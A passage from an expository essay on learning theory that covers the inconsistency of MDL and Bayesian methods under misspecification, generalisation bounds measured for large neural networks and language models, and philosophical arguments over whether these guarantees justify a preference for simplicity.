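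Grünwald and Langford prove the result for any lowest risk μ between 0 and 1/2, with bad predictors whose risk can be anywhere up to H(μ)/2. The largest gap between the two risks is about 0.16, at μ = 0.2. The result applies to MDL and to a common Bayesian method that starts from prior weights on the predictors and picks the one most probable given the data. A full Bayesian method instead takes a vote of all the predictors, weighted by their probability. For this method, Grünwald and Langford prove the result on a modified problem, in which test 0 is also no better than a coin toss for hard patients and the other tests are sometimes all wrong at once for easy ones. The gap is then at least 0.05 for suitable settings, and they prove that it can't exceed about 0.06 in this construction. They suspect that the largest possible gap for the full Bayesian method is as large as for the other methods.

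The result holds even if the prior weights are correct, meaning that the good test is drawn at random with those weights. The weights must decline slowly, roughly like 1/k for test k. If they decline like 1/k², the argument still works, but only when the lowest risk is small, and the gap is smaller, at most 0.02 at μ = 0.05. This cannot happen in a class of finite VC dimension, because its predictors can produce too few different labellings for one of them to fit by luck at every sample size.

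### Repairs

The simplest fix is the square-root penalty. Grünwald and Langford prove that the rule with this penalty comes arbitrarily close to the lowest risk in any countable class, whatever the distribution. We can check this in the example. If a share p of patients is hard, the lucky test's penalty is at least √(p ln 2 / 2). For every p up to 1, this is more than p/2, the true risk of a bad test. Andrew Barron in 1990 and Kenji Yamanishi in 1998 had already modified MDL to make it consistent for classification, and David McAllester did the same for Bayesian averaging in 1999. These modifications give up the fast rate that MDL and Bayesian methods can reach when the model is right.

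Another option is to make the model correct by allowing the noise to vary in every possible way. Some versions of MDL for decision trees do this by estimating a separate error rate for each leaf. Grünwald and Langford expect that such a large model may need much more data.

A third idea is to add all weighted mixtures of the predictors to the model. Existing theorems suggest that Bayesian inference would then converge to the mixture whose probability forecasts are closest to the truth. A small example shows that this mixture may err more often than a single predictor. Suppose there are three tests. For each patient, one test chosen at random is right, and the other two both show the result of the same coin toss. Each test errs for a third of patients. The best mixture weights the tests equally, which amounts to a majority vote. The vote errs for half of patients, because the two tests that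 share a coin toss always decide it.

The repair that later work has studied most keeps the model and gives the data less influence. In *Safe learning*, Grünwald (2010) presents a form of the counterexample in which the best distribution in the model is very close to the truth and has half of the prior weight, and considers how to adjust Bayes and MDL when the model is wrong. The adjustment multiplies the error term by a factor between 0 and 1, often called the learning rate, where 1 gives the ordinary method. In the clinic's example, any factor below 0.83 makes MDL choose test 0 on large samples, since 0.72 times that factor is then less than 0.6. No fixed factor works for all problems, because the upper limit on the factor tends to zero as the lowest risk does. If the best test errs for 1% of patients, for example, the factor may have to be below 0.25. The user therefore has to estimate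 the factor from the data.

Later theorems show that ordinary Bayesian inference does converge under some kinds of misspecification, but they need much stronger conditions than the theorems for correct models. In experiments with ridge regression, which fits linear models with a penalty on large coefficients, ordinary Bayesian inference with a wrong model took longer to settle on the best parameters but eventually did so. The blog post *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it* reports cases in other settings where Bayesian methods need more data than leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one example at a time, and describes a remedy from the coding theory that underlies MDL.

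### Whether real problems resemble these

The ranking of the three methods on the interval problem was observed for one kind of target. Kearns and colleagues found similar results for a target chosen at random, but all their targets were rules on a line, where ERM is easy to compute. They also proved in general that hold-out selection stays close to the best of the fitted predictors unless the held-out part of the sample is critical for fitting, so this behaviour seems more likely than the ranking to carry over to other problems.

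Several people told Grünwald and Langford that their learning problem is unnatural. They agree that it is unlikely to arise in practice, but say related failures may occur in more ordinary problems, and cite one in regression. The assumption that the noise is the same for all patients is often wrong. To check that Bayesians would actually turn predictors into probability models the way they had, they asked three Bayesians how they would handle such a list of predictors, and all three proposed the same model.

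Real problems may not have enough independent tests to cause this failure. It lasts only while there are enough tests for one to be perfect by luck, so with a finite list it disappears once the number of patients is well above the base-2 logarithm of the list's length, which is 20 for a million tests. Misleading MDL with 1,000 patients takes about 2^600 tests whose results on hard patients are unrelated to one another. A rich class such as all computer programs of up to 600 bits contains that many predictors, but many of them behave alike, and a constructed example can't show how often enough of them differ in the harmful way on real data.

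## Generalisation bounds measured on large neural networks

Nobody knows the distribution that photographs or text come from, so a neural network's true risk on such data can't be computed exactly. Researchers can still test the theory by computing a bound on the true risk from the training sample and comparing it with the network's error on held-out examples. With 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true risk within 0.014 of that error with probability 0.95, which is accurate enough to show how loose the bound is.

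Researchers call a bound vacuous if it allows a risk as high as that of guessing. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, so guessing has a risk of 0.9 and any bound of 0.9 or more is vacuous. Held-out error already estimates the risk, so a bound is mainly of interest as an explanation. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) argue that a held-out set gives little insight into why a learner succeeds, whereas a good bound would predict how learners behave under many conditions.

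A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a few examples at a time and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on them. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than there are training examples.

Bounds based on VC dimension are too large to be useful for large neural networks. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give the usual one as depth times width divided by √n, ignoring constants, where n is the number of training examples. For a network with five layers of 1,024 units trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, this is about 21. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2.6 billion images.

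### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, leaving the training settings unchanged. SGD fitted the random labels perfectly. This made it hard to believe that SGD reaches only a small part of the class, and that the bound should use the capacity of that part. When they instead corrupted each label with some probability, the error on new images rose to 90% as that probability approached 1. With the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training set almost perfectly, yet they predicted new images well.

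If a class fits random labels perfectly, the Rademacher penalty from an earlier section takes its largest possible value, and the bound is vacuous whatever the true labels are. Restricting the class to the predictors that SGD reaches does not help, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If those predictors formed a class of low capacity, their empirical and true risks would be close. With random labels the true risk is 0.9, so the empirical risk would also have to be high, but it was zero.

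Zhang and colleagues also turned off three methods of reducing overfitting: training on altered copies of the images, penalising large weights, and disabling random units during training. The networks did slightly worse without them but still predicted well. So a learner can do well with a class of very large capacity and without trading fit for simplicity. This is consistent with the theorems about SRM, which guarantee low risk under certain conditions but do not rule it out under others.

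If the labels are noisy, a perfect fit also forces a minimum gap between the empirical and true risks. In the clinic's problem, a rule that reproduces all the records has an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of at least L* = 0.10, however many patients there are. A bound of 0.12 on the risk of such a rule would still be very informative, so Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far in concluding that any bound on the gap would be vacuous. The minimum gap does mean that the rule cannot belong to a class with uniform convergence, where the gap would tend to zero as the number of patients grows.

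### A problem on which uniform convergence fails

After 2017, many researchers tried to derive bounds from properties of the networks that SGD finds, such as the size of their weights. Nagarajan and Kolter computed two such bounds for the five-layer network above, training it on samples of different sizes until it classified 99% of the training images by a wide margin. The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew like n^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by about 4.8. They trained on one image at a time, and the bounds scaled better with sample size when the batches were larger.

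They then constructed a problem on which uniform convergence fails even for the smallest class one could reasonably choose. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts:

- The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n.
- The noise consists of D independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D, so that their squares add up to about 32.

The learner is a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. Training adds each input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The weights therefore contain n copies of the signal, which all point the same way, along with every noise vector in the sample. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the table gives the classifier's output, counted as positive when it favours the correct label.

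| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets every example in its training sample S right and errs on about one new example in 25,000. But if we reverse the noise vector of every training example, keeping its signal and label, the classifier gets every example in the resulting sample S′ wrong. S′ is exactly as likely as S because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

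Uniform convergence therefore cannot give a useful bound here. A guarantee with failure probability δ may exclude a set of samples with total probability up to δ. On every remaining sample, the empirical risk of every predictor learned from any remaining sample must be within the bound of its true risk. Since S and its mirror image S′ are equally likely, the probability that at least one of them is excluded is at most 2δ. For small δ, some sample S and its mirror image S′ therefore both remain. The predictor learned from this S has a true risk near 0 and an empirical risk of 1 on S′, so the bound must be close to 1. This holds even though the class contains only predictors the learner might return, all with tiny true risk.

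Two-sided uniform convergence fails here because the empirical risk on S′ is far higher than the true risk. A risk guarantee only requires that the true risk not be much higher than the empirical risk, which is always the case here. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided form of uniform convergence, but point out that existing techniques bound the gap in both directions. They also say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with an explicit penalty on the weights.

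The same thing happened in a network trained in the ordinary way. The network had 100,000 hidden units and learned to tell which of two spheres, with radius 1 and 1.1, a 1,000-dimensional input lay on. Its test error fell roughly like 1/√n as the number of training examples n grew from 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points, which again form a sample as likely as the original. They suspect that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points.

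### Replies in defence of uniform convergence

In the linear example it is obvious which part of the classifier does the work. If we delete the weights on the noise, the remaining classifier makes no errors and has very few parameters. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this into a method. They compare the learned predictor ĥ with a surrogate Q, a similar predictor that depends less on the sample, and split the expected gap as

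E[L(ĥ) − L_S(ĥ)] = E[L(ĥ) − L(Q)] + E[L(Q) − L_S(Q)] + E[L_S(Q) − L_S(ĥ)].

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle term, which it can do if the surrogates form a small enough class. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights makes the last two terms zero and the first about 0.00004.

Their variation on the example above shows how much of the training data the surrogate has to discard. Each input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of them are 1s. An artificial learner classifies every string correctly except those made by flipping every bit of a training example. With 10,000 examples of 40 bits, its true risk is below one in a hundred million, but it errs on nearly all the flipped strings, which again form a sample as likely as the original. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training example with random bits. Their bound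 on the expected gap is about 0.07 for k = 20 and 0.002 for k = 25.

To bound the first term, one must show that ĥ and Q have similar true risks, which requires an argument outside uniform convergence. In the linear example, that argument uses the exact distribution of the noise. Negrea and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the method as one in which uniform convergence supplies only part of the explanation.

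Another reply, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), bounds the true risk of only those predictors in a class that fit the given sample perfectly. This excludes pairs like the one that broke the bound above, because the predictor learned from S does not fit S′. The new bound applies to linear regression with Gaussian inputs and depends on the class's Gaussian width, which measures how far the class extends in a typical random direction. A 2022 thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, observed that the early replies needed either a surrogate predictor or a restricted problem, and this reply also needs a restricted problem. None of these replies gives a numerical bound for a trained network on real images.

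### When a larger class does better

Statisticians call a perfect fit to noisy data benign overfitting if it does little harm to the true risk. The linear example becomes a case of this if we flip each label with probability 0.1, so that L* = 0.10. The signal now contributes 3.2 towards the unflipped label, and the stored noise still contributes 32 towards the training label, so the classifier reproduces every training label, including the flipped ones. On new inputs it disagrees with the unflipped label about 8 times in 10,000, which gives a true risk of 0.1006.

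The 1,000 memorised labels almost never matter because they are spread thinly over a million weights. With D = 100,000, the stored noise would disturb the output on new inputs by about 3.2 instead of 1, and the true risk would be 0.23. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler found the conditions under which overfitting is similarly harmless in linear regression with more weights than examples, when the learner chooses the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Roughly, the inputs must vary strongly in a number of directions that is small compared with n, and weakly in a number that is large compared with n. These are conditions on the distribution, so a user cannot obtain benign overfitting just by choosing a large class.

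Double descent is a related pattern that appears when the model grows and the data stay fixed. Mikhail Belkin and co-authors drew attention to it in 2019 for neural networks, ensembles of decision trees and other methods. The test error first falls and then rises, as one would expect from the trade-off between approximation and estimation error. It peaks near the size at which the model can just fit the training set perfectly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. SRM over classes ordered by number of weights would stop before the peak, whereas a far larger class without any explicit penalty can do better.

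Defenders of the classical theory answer that the number of weights is the wrong measure of capacity. *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent* (2022) attributes the second descent to perfect fits with small weights. It finds that the classical bounds predict the whole curve for simplified networks whose VC dimension can be estimated. This explanation amounts to SRM with a structure ordered by the norm of the weights, like the one in the section on SRM's guarantees. Under this ordering, a larger network can fall into a smaller class. If it can reproduce a smaller network by setting its extra weights to zero, the smallest norm among its perfect fits is no larger than the smaller network's. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues showed that SGD converges to a perfect fit with small norm, so training favours small norms even without an explicit penalty.

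So far, this describes how deep networks behave but doesn't give a bound. The norms that Nagarajan and Kolter measured grew with the sample size. The 2022 thesis also cites a large comparison by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, in which many proposed complexity measures correlated negatively with good performance on new data. Alicia Curth and co-authors showed in 2023 that for several other methods, error follows the classical curve, with no second descent, if one counts effective parameters, but they didn't study deep learning.

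### Short descriptions of large networks

The bounds that give useful numbers for deep networks are related to the description-length bound, which adds √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n) to the empirical risk of a predictor described in b bits. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, so the added term is about 15 for a network with a million 32-bit weights. Reducing this term to 0.1 would require describing the network in about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes.

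Large networks can be compressed surprisingly well. One method chooses a small random set of directions before training and lets the weights move only along these, so only a few coordinates need to be recorded, at low precision. Using techniques of this kind, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network with millions of weights errs on at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images, with probability at least 95%. To get a bound this low from the square-root form above, the network's description must be shorter than about 4,000 bits, even if the network fits the training set perfectly.

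PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, limit the average risk of a predictor drawn from a distribution Q. Before seeing the data, the user fixes a distribution P over all predictors, which plays the role of the weights 2^(−b). The term b ln 2 then becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average over Q of the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's. If Q puts all its probability on a single predictor with weight 2^(−b), the divergence is b ln 2 again. If Q instead chooses uniformly among 1,024 predictors that all fit the data well, each with a 20-bit description, the divergence corresponds to only 10 bits, because it no longer matters which of them we pick. Similarly, if small changes to a network's weights barely affect its error, we need only a rough description of the weights.

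Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain nonvacuous bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. They searched for the distribution Q over weights that minimised the bound, so the guarantee holds for a network that draws its weights at random from Q, not for the one SGD returned. The same limitation recurs in later work, where the bound often applies to a compressed version of the original network.

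These bounds can distinguish real labels from random ones. Describing 50,000 random labels with ten possible values takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them can't normally have a shorter description. The added term is then at least 1.07, so the bound is correctly vacuous.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its risk is the average loss per token, −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens of a common vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound this risk for models trained on a number of tokens proportional to their number of weights. If C is the length of the model's description in bits per training token, multiplied by ln 2, their bound adds roughly

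C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

to the training loss, where V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ depends on how much the loss varies between tokens. With 20 training tokens per weight and 4 bits per weight, C is 0.14, and the added terms come to about 2.0 even if Σ is zero. This is far from vacuous but still a large amount for a loss per token. It also hardly shrinks as models grow, because the number of bits per token stays the same. The improvement with scale that they prove comes from the other ingredients, namely a smaller variation of the loss and a smaller loss of quality from storing weights at 4 bits.

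*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) obtains much shorter descriptions by recording how a model was trained instead of its weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text using a random number generator with a known seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one batch by a rule that makes it resemble a sample from the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the procedure repeats. The description consists only of the position of each selected batch in the student's list of candidates. When student and teacher already agree, the selected batch is one of the first candidates, so its position takes only a few bits. The student's initial weights, the seed and the positions are enough to repeat the training and obtain exactly the same student.

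The length of this description depends on how much the teacher had to correct, not on the number of weights. For models trained with 20 tokens per weight, it is close to one bit per weight, which lowers the added terms in the formula above from about 2.0 to about 0.6, again without Σ. The length per weight fell roughly as a power of model size, so the bound improved as models grew. If that trend continued, the certified gap between training and test loss would tend to zero. At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter total descriptions than smaller ones. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then got worse as the model overfitted.

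The certificate covers only the student model. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the description without writing it out, because the time needed to find the positions grows exponentially with the disagreement between the student and the teacher.

Other recent work applies the same idea to smaller choices made on top of a finished model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes only the change that further training makes to the weights, and treats the original model as fixed in advance. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the risk of prompts that a program has optimised on a small set of examples. The prior weight given to each prompt matters a great deal. If all strings of 100 tokens from the vocabulary above get equal weight, a prompt costs about 1,560 bits, and with 1,000 examples the description-length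 bound adds 0.74 to the empirical risk. If the weights come from a language model under which the prompt costs 4 bits per token, the bound adds 0.37. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026) applies the approach to language models that act as judges.

### Why no bound is accurate everywhere

One might hope for a formula that takes the training sample and the learned predictor and always comes out close to the true risk. Gastpar and colleagues prove that for overparameterised classes there is none. Suppose the class shatters d points, all equally likely, a fair coin decides the label of each, and the sample has at most d/2 examples. Consider two learners:

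- One ignores the data and always returns a certain labelling, which happens to be the true one. Its true risk is 0.
- The other returns a random labelling that fits the sample. It is wrong on about half of the unseen points, so its true risk is at least about 1/4.

In both cases, the formula receives labels that look like coin tosses and a sample that agrees with them perfectly. Nothing in this input distinguishes the cases, so the formula's result is off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. A held-out set would reveal the difference, because the second learner errs on it, but the formula uses only the training data. According to the paper, this can happen even with an ordinary distribution, such as a fixed collection of photographs, provided one assumes nothing about how the labels relate to the images.

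Letting the formula depend on the learning algorithm helps only to a degree. Suppose the learner uses the parity rules of the previous section, which answer 1 if an odd number of chosen bits are 1, on strings of more than n bits, and prefers rules that use only the first n. With probability about 0.29, exactly one preferred rule fits each possible labelling of the n sampled strings, and the learner returns the one that fits the observed labels. Its risk is 0 if the true rule is a preferred one and 1/2 otherwise, but the samples look the same in both cases. In at least one of them, any estimate is therefore off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.14. With 11 labels instead of two, the error is about 0.45 with probability above 0.4. In general, if an algorithm learns some part of a rich class well, no estimate of its risk is accurate on every distribution.

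This trade-off also limits bounds based on stability, which Nagarajan and Kolter suggested as an alternative. A learning algorithm is uniformly stable if leaving out any one training example changes its loss on any input by at most a small amount β(n). *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the resulting guarantees need no uniform convergence and favour no particular kind of predictor. However, *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) states that such bounds are often vacuous too for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

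This is consistent with the bounds measured for compressed networks. The description-length bound holds for every distribution, but it is close to the true error only if the predictor has a short description. A learner that returns a correct but irregular labelling gets a vacuous bound. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover.

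### Whether the old theory was enough

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that understanding deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise a class for everything it could fit, whereas description-length bounds, which have long been in textbooks, and PAC-Bayes bounds penalise only the learned predictor. Wilson recommends combining a very flexible class with a mild preference for some of its members. For example, a degree-150 polynomial whose higher-order coefficients are penalised more heavily fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise perfectly. Gaussian processes, another standard method, reproduce the results of Zhang and colleagues on partly corrupted labels. SRM can also express such a preference, but Wilson thinks people use it too narrowly, to choose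 a class of intermediate size.

Wilson is right that these phenomena do not refute the classical results, and that the bounds distinguish real labels from random ones. The disagreement is over how much the bounds explain. A bound shows that a network which fits the data and has a short description will have a low risk, but not why training on real photographs or text produces such a network. Wilson offers experimental evidence on that question. Larger networks tend to be more compressible after training. Networks found by drawing weights at random until one fits the data can perform about as well as those trained by SGD, which suggests that good solutions vastly outnumber bad ones. Wilson writes that it is an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

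Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bounds are tight only under an assumption about the learning problem, namely that the networks that fit the data are compressible under weights fixed in advance. The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues support the need for an assumption, because they show that without one no bound computed from the training data could be accurate. But one can check part of this assumption for a given network by compressing it, whereas many of the assumptions in earlier sections cannot be checked at all.

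Even a very tight bound of this kind, like the clinic's certificates, does not show how close the network is to the lowest possible risk. For a language model, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, which is well above zero and unknown. The expected loss equals this entropy plus the divergence between the true distribution of text and the model's. A model with a certified loss of 3 per token could be perfect, if the entropy is 3, or could be 1 above the minimum, if the entropy is 2. If the certified gap between training and test loss did vanish with scale, we would know the expected loss almost exactly, but not how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence.

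## Whether the guarantees justify a preference for simplicity

If two rules fit the sample equally well, the description-length bound gives a better guarantee for the shorter one. Those who think learning theory vindicates Occam's razor argue that a better guarantee is a reason to expect fewer errors, so we should prefer the simpler rule. SRM extends this preference to rules that fit unequally well by setting how much fit we should give up for a given gain in simplicity.

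In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Sterkenburg quotes in a 2025 paper, distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. The first recommends simpler rules because simplicity is desirable in itself, and the second because simpler rules are likely to make fewer errors on new cases. Learning theorems could support only the second, and Domingos denied that they do.

### Simple rules or small classes

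As Domingos reads them, the theorems concern a small set of rules that someone selects before looking at the data. If one of these rules agrees closely with the data, it will probably do well on new cases too. The rules need not be simple, and the theorems don't show which set to select.

The clinic could, for example, draw up a list of 1,000 rules, each with 500 randomly placed intervals. With 10,000 patients, the finite-class margin is 0.023 for this list and 0.025 for all 5,051 single intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.01. The complicated rules have the slightly better guarantee because there are fewer of them. Probably none of them predicts the disease well, but the margin does not depend on how well they predict.

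Judea Pearl had made the same observation in 1978, nine years before Blumer and colleagues published their compression theorem. He studied sets of hypotheses that can be stated in short sentences of some language, and noted that any other set of the same size would have given identical results. Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes the point with programs whose serial number is a prime no larger than n, the number of examples. There are about n/ln n of them, so the union bound works, and it would work equally well for a random set of the same density. The note describes most of these programs as very long. But if we number programs from the shortest upwards, a serial number up to n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million examples, so the clinic's list illustrates the point more clearly.

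The proof by Blumer and colleagues uses only the number C of hypotheses that an Occam algorithm might return. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann uses this to prove a rival theorem, in which an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that chooses among the C most complex hypotheses, instead of the C simplest, needs the same number of examples. If the original theorem justified a preference for simplicity, this one would justify a preference for complexity. Herrmann also argues that the original relies on an unstated assumption. Nobody knows the true rule beforehand, so the C simplest hypotheses may not include it, and the algorithm then works only if the class contains many rules similar to the true one.

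*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* replies to both points. An infinite list of descriptions has no longest members, so an Anti-Occam algorithm generally has no starting point. An Occam algorithm also needs no assumption about similarity, because its length limit is at least the length of the target's description, so the target is always among the candidates. Someone who doesn't know that length can start with the shortest descriptions and gradually allow longer ones. Someone who restricts the search to C rules of another kind can't count on finding the target without knowing something about it.

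The reply still agrees with Herrmann that the theorem gives no epistemic reason to favour simplicity. Description length is convenient because it has a lowest value and gives every rule a finite place in the search, and another parameter with these properties would do as well. The clinic could put a million random rules with a thousand intervals each at the head of its list, just as it could give the shortest code to its director's favourite rule. It would then prefer any of them to a rule with two intervals at equal fit, and the guarantee would still hold. The reply also suggests that readers treat the remarks on Occam's razor by Blumer and colleagues as "decorative prose", which gives technical results a wider context but makes no philosophical claim.

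### Whether capacity is a kind of simplicity

A defender of the razor can answer that SRM penalises classes rather than single rules, according to their VC dimension, so the relevant simplicity would be that of a class. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni resisted this step in a 2007 book on induction and learning theory. Sterkenburg reports that they put "simplicity" in quotation marks and describe SRM as trading fit against "something else". Their reason is that the class of sine rules has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. If a class with one parameter counts as simple, then VC dimension does not measure simplicity. Vapnik, who understood the razor as a preference for few free parameters, suggested in 1998 that statistical theory should perhaps discard it.

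Sterkenburg replies that the number of parameters is a poor measure because it depends on how we write a rule down. For example, a half-plane rule predicts 1 at the points (x₁, x₂) with a + bx₁ + cx₂ ≥ 0. If we write a as the sum of two numbers, the class gains a fourth parameter but no new rules. Its VC dimension stays 3, because VC dimension depends only on which labellings the rules can produce. A one-to-one recoding of the inputs does not change the VC dimension either. If the clinic's device scrambled the digits of x by a fixed code of this kind, an interval would turn into scattered fragments, but the class of all such sets would still have VC dimension 2.

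The philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out in 2009 that VC dimension does change if we treat every pair of observations as one example. But that also halves the number of examples and leaves the guarantee unchanged. Capacity also matches one older idea of simplicity. Karl Popper equated the simplicity of a theory with its falsifiability, and a sample cannot refute a class that fits every possible labelling of that sample.

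Calling a class of low capacity simple is therefore reasonable, but it does not answer Domingos's objection. A class whose only member is a rule with 500 intervals has VC dimension 0, the lowest possible. Sterkenburg accepts that there is no formal link between the simplicity of a class and the simplicity of its members.

In a 2008 review, Kevin Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson also criticised Harman and Kulkarni for mentioning only universal consistency in their book's case for the reliability of SRM, and pointed to the guarantees at a given sample size. This matters for the argument about simplicity because the nearest-neighbour rule is also universally consistent but does not rank rules by complexity. Consistency alone therefore gives no reason to prefer a method that does.

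### Simple worlds and complex worlds

The benefit of preferring small classes should depend on whether they contain the good rules. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, tried to quantify this. Their learner has two classes of models, S and C. Neither contains the other, and C has the larger VC dimension. A model from S generates the data in a "simple world", and a model from C does so in a "complex world", with a little noise added in both cases. The learner fits the best model in each class and has to choose the right class.

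Let Δ be the difference between the lowest true risks in the two classes, and let p_S and p_C be bounds on the gap between empirical and true risk in each class.

- ERM compares the two lowest empirical risks. Each may be off by its margin, so ERM chooses correctly in either world once p_S + p_C < Δ.
- SRM adds the margins as penalties. In the simple world, the score of S is at most its lowest true risk plus 2p_S, and the score of C is at least its lowest true risk, so 2p_S < Δ is enough.
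- In the complex world the classes swap roles, and SRM chooses correctly once 2p_C < Δ.

Suppose S has VC dimension 3, C has VC dimension 30, risks lie between 0 and 1, Δ is 0.1, and δ is 0.05. Their formula for the margins then gives these sample sizes:

| World | ERM | SRM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 53,000 | 14,200 |
| Complex | 53,000 | 122,000 |

The table does not support Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues' conclusion that a preference for simplicity provably slows learning down in some situations. Each number in it is a sample size that is enough for the method to succeed, but may be more than the method needs. SRM might find the right class in the complex world after 5,000 examples and ERM only after 50,000, and the table would still be correct. Proving that SRM is slower would require a sample size at which ERM succeeds and SRM fails. Sterkenburg makes this objection, and Bargagli Stoffi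 and colleagues acknowledge that their sample sizes are sufficient and not necessary. They expect the sizes needed in the worst case to rank the methods in the same order, but have not proved it.

Nevertheless, SRM can be slower, as the clinic's original problem shows without any comparison of bounds. With the penalty of Devroye and colleagues, SRM keeps choosing a single interval long after ERM with two intervals has come close to the Bayes risk. Smaller penalties remove most of this delay, so the delay is due at least as much to the size of the penalty as to the preference for few intervals.

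The philosopher John Norton goes further and holds that simplicity in induction only stands in for facts about the domain. On this view, someone who fits a curve relies on an assumption about how errors arise, a way of writing curves that gives the true ones short descriptions, and an order of families in which earlier ones correspond to stronger or more probable processes. The clinic's preference for few intervals would be justified if doctors knew that the disease occurs within one or two ranges of x, and simplicity would add no further justification.

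Sterkenburg answers with a remark from Grünwald's 2007 book that a learning method is a strategy, so it can be "clever" or "stupid" but not true or false. Using simple models on small samples may be clever even if a complicated process generated the data. Sterkenburg's example is universal consistency. When x is real-valued, SRM converges to the Bayes risk whether or not a simple class contains the best classifier, while ERM over the whole superclass may not. But consistency does not require trading fit for simplicity, because ERM on a fixed schedule and the nearest-neighbour rule are consistent without that trade-off.

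Norton's view also explains why some preferences for simplicity do well in practice. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* argues that neural networks favour functions with short descriptions and learn the great majority of others poorly. It concludes that the open question about their success is about the world, namely why the data people care about are so simple.

### A structure made to fit the data

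In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised a difficulty for a related method that penalises parameters, and the same difficulty applies to SRM. For any rule that fits the data perfectly, such as one with a tiny interval around every positive case, the clinic can imagine, after seeing the data, a structure that puts the rule in a class of its own near the start. SRM with that structure would have chosen the rule, so the advice to trade fit for simplicity seems empty.

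The guarantee does not cover such a structure because the failure probability δ must bound the chance of drawing a sample on which at least one rule in the structure looks much better than it is. The proof adds up this chance over all the rules, so such samples must be rare enough for each rule that the total stays small. They are very rare for the rule with tiny intervals. Its true risk is about 0.34, so if the clinic had written down exactly this rule before collecting 1,000 records, the chance of a perfect fit would have been 0.66^1000, or about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. But every possible sample has its own rule of this kind, so whatever sample the clinic draws, at least one of these rules fits it perfectly.

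Sterkenburg infers that any advice we draw from the guarantees must depend on the structure. Once we have fixed a structure, trading fit against its penalties is a good idea. No theorem supports the unconditional advice to prefer a straight boundary to a curved one at equal fit.

The clinic's conclusions after running SRM are limited in a similar way. A bound that holds with probability 0.95 before sampling need not hold with probability 0.95 for the rule the clinic obtained, which either satisfies the bound or does not. The clinic needs a further principle, and statisticians have offered two. Ronald Fisher would reason that either the bound holds or something improbable has happened, and would dismiss the second possibility. Jerzy Neyman would recommend always acting on such bounds, because someone who does so goes wrong at most 5% of the time.

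### Arguments from growing samples

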